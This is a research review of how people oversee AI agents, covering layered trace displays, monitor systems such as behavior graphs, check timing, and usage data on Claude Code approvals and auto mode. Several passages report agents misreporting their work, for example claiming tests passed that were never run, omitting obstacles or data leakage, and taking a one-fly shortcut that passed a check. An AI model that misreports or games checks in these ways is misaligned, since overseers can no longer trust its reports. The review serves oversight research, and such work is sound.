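Other features of the experiment may have made the interface look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the checklists and highlighted the evidence by hand, and an automatic version would make mistakes. Half the answers were wrong, which gave people good reason to check them carefully.

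The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and both models are now well out of date. A more accurate agent would not change the proportion of wrong answers shown, because the researchers chose it. But the errors that newer agents still make may be harder to see than, for example, a price that the agent openly estimated in the trace.

### Why a reasonable process was persuasive

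In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another said the steps seemed logical.

An agent can follow a good plan and still get a wrong result. The right way to do the aquarium task is to visit the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. Some people used the flowchart to find a missing step, but it can't reveal a step that the agent carried out badly.

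People also compared the agent's process with what they would have done themselves. This is a sensible way to find odd decisions, but it gives false reassurance when the agent takes the expected steps and makes a mistake in one of them. The analyst with the sales forecast, for example, would also have merged the tables, cleaned them and fitted a forecast, in that order.

Evidence could persuade people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. These checks are easy and have a clear result, so people may overestimate how much a successful check shows.

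Assumptions helped some people because they pointed to places where the agent could have done something else. One participant said citations lead readers along the agent's path, whereas assumptions show them the other options. Two people in the second study used the assumptions to find errors. In the third, one person liked being told that the agent had picked the most common breed of dog, which would otherwise have taken a lot of reading to discover. The analyst would have a reason to question "treated unmatched rows as errors" that "cleaned the data" would not provide.

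But a list of assumptions can only help with the ones it includes. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum were Washington residents and that visitors to the aquarium were not. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have taken the easiest option each time, and an agent that does this may not record that it made a choice. Two participants reasonably suspected that the list was incomplete when it was short or empty.

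The lists also included little about what the agent had not done. Participants wanted to know which sources it had ignored and what it had searched for but not found. The specification partly met this need by separating information the agent could not find from information that contradicted a requirement.

The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace indicated that the agent had met it, even when the trace was wrong, so the overview was only as accurate as the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to the false confidence, and this seems likely.

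### Whether the summary matches the work

Even an agent's list of its own actions can be wrong. In a preliminary study of eight people using three commercial and open-source agents, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

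Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that coding agents' final reports mentioned about one action in 11, also tested whether the reports described the work done or the original plan. They sorted planned, actual and reported actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the sequences.

Suppose an agent plans to read two tables, write a merged one and run a check. It does the first two but skips the check, then reports doing all three. All three reported actions appear in the plan in the right order, but only two appear in the log. The researchers' index is the share of reported actions that match the plan minus the share that match the log, which here is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

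In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (correlation 0.55). This is a problem for supervisors, who most need an accurate report when the agent has changed course.

The measure is crude. A typical report contained only four claims, and with only six types of action, deleting refunds counts the same as correcting a date. Both variables in the correlation also depend on the same log. If the log missed or miscategorized an action, the agent would seem to have departed further from its plan and its report would seem less accurate, even if neither was true. The finding is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that reports get results wrong more often when plans change.

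Some reports contained claims that the log did not support. According to one, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays mark any claimed result that no action in the log verifies. An ordinary program could do some of this, for instance by checking the log for a test command before displaying "tests passed".

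They do not estimate how common such claims are, because their automatic check was unreliable. In a sample of 99 claims, a language model classified 66 as supported by the logs, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36. A display that used a similar model to check off requirements could therefore mark too many as met.

A newer, more capable model can be worse at reporting obstacles to its work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says they otherwise performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The two tests don't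 measure how often the omissions happen in ordinary use.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal that it misrepresented its work. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the reasoning of models that do this often shows no plan to deceive. One model used rough calculations to justify the conclusion that it might have succeeded. The lowest layer of a display therefore needs records that the agent did not write, such as tool outputs and row counts before and after each change.

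### Choosing which decisions to show

A supervisor can't inspect all of those records, so something has to pick out the important ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which is meant to help a second AI system, the monitor, find decisions that a person should verify. In one example, close to the analyst's problem, an agent that drops incomplete records may change which people an analysis describes.

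For a trace, the method has three steps:

1. An ordinary program splits the trace into small pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a command with its result. Each piece keeps a label that shows where it came from.
2. The program groups the pieces into behaviours, each consisting of what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It then groups the behaviours by task.
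3. The monitor reads this organized version, lists the decisions a person should check, and links each one to its evidence.

In the analyst's case, the result might be a single entry recording that the agent deleted 4,100 unmatched rows, with links to the original request, the deletion command and the row counts. The analyst would see the decision first instead of searching for it at step 212.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with eight language models as monitors. One of their three tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to. With the plain trace, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. With the graph, they did so in 37% to 61%, and all eight models improved.

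Long traces were harder. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% on the shortest third of the plain traces to 42% on the longest third. The graph raised the share on the longest third by about 11 percentage points, but almost half of those sessions still lacked a correct piece of evidence.

In another test, the researchers changed how a program behaved in ways its existing tests did not catch. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. People who supervise automation show a similar gap between perception and comprehension.

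The scores measure how well machine monitors perform, so they do not show that people oversee agents better with this method. Someone would still have to read the monitor's list, recognize which decisions were wrong and act on them. The researchers also added the method to Codex for five research tasks, and Codex then disclosed problems that it had left out without the method. For example, it disclosed that validation data, which should be kept aside for checking a model, had leaked into the model's training. These examples are useful, but five chosen cases cannot establish how often the method would help.

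The real sessions are also limited to ones where the user objected to a decision, so they leave out errors that users never noticed. The test with altered programs partly makes up for this, because the researchers knew about every change, even those a user might have missed.

### Asking people to check

With all of these displays, the supervisor decides when to look closely. Alternatively, the agent can stop at planned points and ask the supervisor to confirm that the work so far is correct.

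Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of these stops as a way to save time. In their preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When something was wrong, they usually went back to the beginning, searched the steps for the error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. A check partway through shortens both the search and the repeated work, but it takes time even when nothing is wrong.

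For example, suppose a 20-step task contains one error, which is equally likely to be at any step. If the supervisor checks only at the end, they review 10.5 steps on average to find it, and the agent then redoes 10.5. With an extra check after step 10, both averages fall to 5.5. If it takes 10 seconds to review a step and 20 seconds to redo one, the extra check saves 150 seconds whenever there is an error. If the check takes 30 seconds, it saves time overall only when more than one task in five contains an error. In the paper's model, the error rate and the time needed can vary from step to step, and the best places to stop are found by working backwards from the end of the task.

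Forty-eight people then tried both planned checks and a single check at the end in simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Planned checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. The simulated agent's speed and accuracy were the same in both cases, so the timing of the checks probably caused the difference.

This is good evidence that planned checks can save time when people can recognize the errors. The agent's mistakes included failing to replace an out-of-stock item and using the wrong ingredient. The model is based on the assumptions that right and wrong results are clearly different and that everything before a successful check is correct. When an error is silent, a check could make matters worse. If the analyst glanced at the merged table after step 220 and approved it, the missing refunds would be in work that nobody expected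 to check again.

The timing rule also minimizes time without accounting for harm. As an agent becomes more reliable, the rule schedules fewer checks, even if the remaining errors are very harmful. A designer could correct for this by including the harm from missed errors in the calculation, or by always stopping the agent before irreversible actions.

The agent could also ask the analyst for a judgement before showing its answer. Before opening the forecast, the analyst might have to estimate last year's revenue after refunds, or say what should happen to a sale that appears in only one database. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose testing them as a remedy for false confidence, and cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on how such functions can reduce over-reliance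 on AI advice.

Writing down an estimate before seeing the agent's result should help supervisors catch silent errors, because it gives them an expectation to compare the result with. Without one, it is difficult to notice that something is odd, and supervisors have to notice this before they ask for an explanation. If the analyst's figure were 4% lower than the agent's, the difference would be a reason to open the next layer, even if the forecast looked fine. Making the estimate would also bring back a little of the active work that the agent took over.

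The question has to be about a figure that the error affects, though. An estimate of total orders would not reveal missing refunds. An analyst who has no idea what to expect might write down anything, and people might start to answer carelessly if the agent asked every time, as they do with approval prompts. None of these experiments tested asking for an estimate first on people supervising AI agents. A direct test would give everyone the same layered display, ask half of them for an estimate before they see it, and count how many in each group found the error.

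## How people supervise AI agents in everyday work

In experiments, people supervise an agent for about an hour and know that someone is studying them. Companies that sell agents have records of months of ordinary use, but these show clicks and commands, not what people were reading or thinking. Interviews and fieldwork help explain the records.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

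Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission before it acts, but users can switch on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the next time it stops.

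Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users are skilled at choosing when to pay attention. But they may instead have withdrawn from review, turning off the prompts and interrupting only when a problem is hard to miss. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

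That figure makes supervision look rarer than it is. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so many turns end before anyone has a reason to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn were equally likely to be interrupted, independently of the others, new users would interrupt at least once in about 19% of four-turn sessions, and experienced users in about 31%. The data don't show how often the agent went wrong, so we can't tell whether 31% is enough.

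The reasons people interrupt agents are only slightly more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which presumably required some understanding of the work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which people can often notice without reading closely. Anthropic does not report the reasons separately for new and experienced users.

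It also does not report interruption rates separately for sessions with and without automatic approval, which would be the best test of the two readings. If the extra interruptions came mainly from automatically approved sessions, users had probably replaced approval with monitoring. If they came mainly from sessions in which people approved each action, the automatically approved sessions may have had very little supervision.

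Experience may not have caused the change. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have differed from other users to begin with. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is impractical. The agent can partly make up for this by asking questions, but only when it recognizes that it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it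 did on the simplest tasks.

There is better evidence linking skilled attention to knowledge of the subject than to experience with the tool. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that an instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Experts apparently delegate more and recover better. However, Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent. A success also counted as verified if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved code or a satisfied user, and a session with an undetected error could have all three.

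Both readings may be right, because experienced users may respond well to visible problems but rarely look for errors that have no visible signs.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively.

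An approval rate alone can't show whether a supervisor is paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which should be refused. A perfectly attentive supervisor would refuse those 30, and one who refused 30 at random would catch about one of them, but both would approve 97% of requests. If only five requests were bad, the perfect supervisor would approve 99.5%, and 97% would look overcautious. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests should have been refused, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

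The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. These settings are better evidence than the approval rate that people have stopped checking each step. But some users may have turned off the prompts because the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage.

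The 39% rate shows that people do not approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it usually appears before the work starts, is in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. A command may require technical knowledge to judge and often arrives after dozens of similar ones. But the rates for plans and commands are not directly comparable, because users may often reject a plan just to ask for a change.

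This contrast fits how people and agents divided decisions in the 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

This division of labour is sensible as long as how the work is done doesn't change the result. Deleting unmatched rows changed what the sales forecast measured, though it looks like a detail of execution. Even an analyst who studied the plan carefully would have missed the problem unless the plan mentioned those rows.

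### Harm in manually and automatically checked sessions

The August article also compares manual approval with auto mode, the automatic check, in everyday use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

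Among flagged sessions, harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but it is difficult to interpret, partly because the percentages leave out sessions that were not flagged.

Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto-mode sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. At a rate of 6.3%, 63 of those flagged sessions would contain serious harm. The corresponding number for auto mode depends on how many of its sessions were flagged.

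| Auto mode sessions flagged | With serious unrequested harm (2.4%) | Compared with 63 manual sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | Much safer |
| 1,000 | 24 | Safer |
| 2,625 | 63 | The same |
| 4,000 | 96 | More dangerous |

Anthropic does not say how often its system flagged each kind of session. The system might flag auto mode sessions more often if they tend to be longer, for example. Both figures omit harm that the system failed to flag.

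The grader model's mistakes matter less if they are random, because they would affect both kinds of session. But the grader and the automatic check may make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that when the check let a dangerous action through, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. A grader that misread consent in the same way would count the harm as requested, making auto mode look safer than it was.

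Users also chose their own mode, and careful users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. That would raise the manual figure even if approval prevented some harm. "Manual" sessions presumably also included actions that a user's standing rules allowed without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Part of the 6.3% may therefore come from actions nobody reviewed.

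The comparison provides some evidence that manual approval, as people ordinarily use it, is no safer than an automatic check, but little evidence about careful approval. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". A fairer comparison would assign users to a mode at random and look for harm in all their sessions, or a random sample of them.

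### What developers say they do

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025, who rarely watched an agent work, also took shortcuts when they reviewed the results:

- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One developer read the plan but did not care what happened "in between".
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people made sure the tests were good enough, nobody would need to read the code.
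- They spot-checked. One looked over the name and inputs of each function before sharing any code, and another checked that the agent had not missed important files.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers were similar.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This is fair, because Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes about ten minutes to read. But all four shortcuts can miss silent errors, because agents depart from their plans, tests cover only what someone thought to test, a spot check can skip the faulty part, and two agents can make the same mistake.

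*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combines 18 interviews with a larger survey. The 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions and oversight could select more than one way of supervising agents.

| Way of supervising | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
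| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

The first row may be consistent with the earlier interviews, in which developers rarely watched, because people can interrupt an agent occasionally without following it closely. The usage data show interruptions in fewer than one turn in ten. The findings may also differ because the developers in the earlier study mostly delegated small tasks.

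The survey supports both readings of the February data. 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible form of selective attention. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee with three hours to finish a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Checking less because of a deadline is not skilled selection, since the deadline doesn't make the work any safer.

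The self-reports may be unreliable. For example, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The paper also warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or haste. A tool that learned from those approvals would ask less often about actions people had stopped checking, which is similar to the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

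Many users seem to want something between constant prompts and no supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

### A correct answer from one fly

Scientists in a computational biology laboratory came across an error of this kind. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork with a team that tests how well agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. (Samir Passi also co-wrote the 2025 interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.)

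In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the results fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

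The lead researcher also had a way to check another task, in which the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and requires knowing about flies but not about code. The analyst could similarly plot monthly refunds and see at once that there were none.

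But a plot like this can look right even when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error, and a shift of one frame is too small to notice on the plot.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, but if the team wrote long ones, they risked doing the scientifically important part of the work themselves. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long version, which cost more to run. Ordinary users face a similar choice, because they lose much of the benefit of delegating if they spell out every step.

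These scientists were better placed to find errors than most supervisors because they had designed the tasks, knew what the answers should be, and examined the logs as part of their job, though they did not watch the agents continuously. A scientist using the same agent for new research would have had no reference answer and little reason to question a plausible result.

In ordinary use, the one-fly analysis would probably have counted as a success. Usage records would have shown a finished task and perhaps a satisfied user, and a user who never noticed the error could not have told an interviewer about it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens to the work after a session ends. The records can also make supervision look worse than it is, since they don't show a colleague reviewing the code the next day. None of these studies thoroughly checked or redid a random sample of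 accepted work, which would be necessary to estimate how many errors nobody found.

### Supervising several agents at once

Automation research suggests that supervisors will miss more when they oversee several agents at once, but most people seem to do so only occasionally. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an undated analysis of 30 days of Claude Code use, found that 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once. Only 6.1% of active time involved more than one session. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff. Six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at a time, and the heaviest user averaged at least 2.32.

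These figures may understate how much people have to supervise. Jellyfish Research could not count helper agents that a session starts on its own. It also measured active sessions, so it may have missed agents that had stopped to wait for an answer.

Such waiting was a common problem for the 14 developers interviewed by Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*. The researchers recruited people at their own organization who often ran several sessions at once, and eight of the 14 usually ran three. The developers started extra sessions to fill the time while an agent worked, then struggled to keep track of them. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification. One developer returned to a session and "couldn't even remember" what they had told the agent to do. An unanswered question mostly wastes time, but a supervisor who has forgotten the instructions will struggle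 to judge the result.

Long and colleagues then built a layered display for this situation. The top layer is a dashboard with one card per task, which shows a one-line summary and blinks when the agent needs attention. The next layer is a longer record of changes and decisions, and the last is the raw logs. The tool also helps developers plan the work. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and reported that keeping track took less effort.

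But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, the result suggests that it is easier to show people which agent needs attention than to give them the understanding they need to correct its work.
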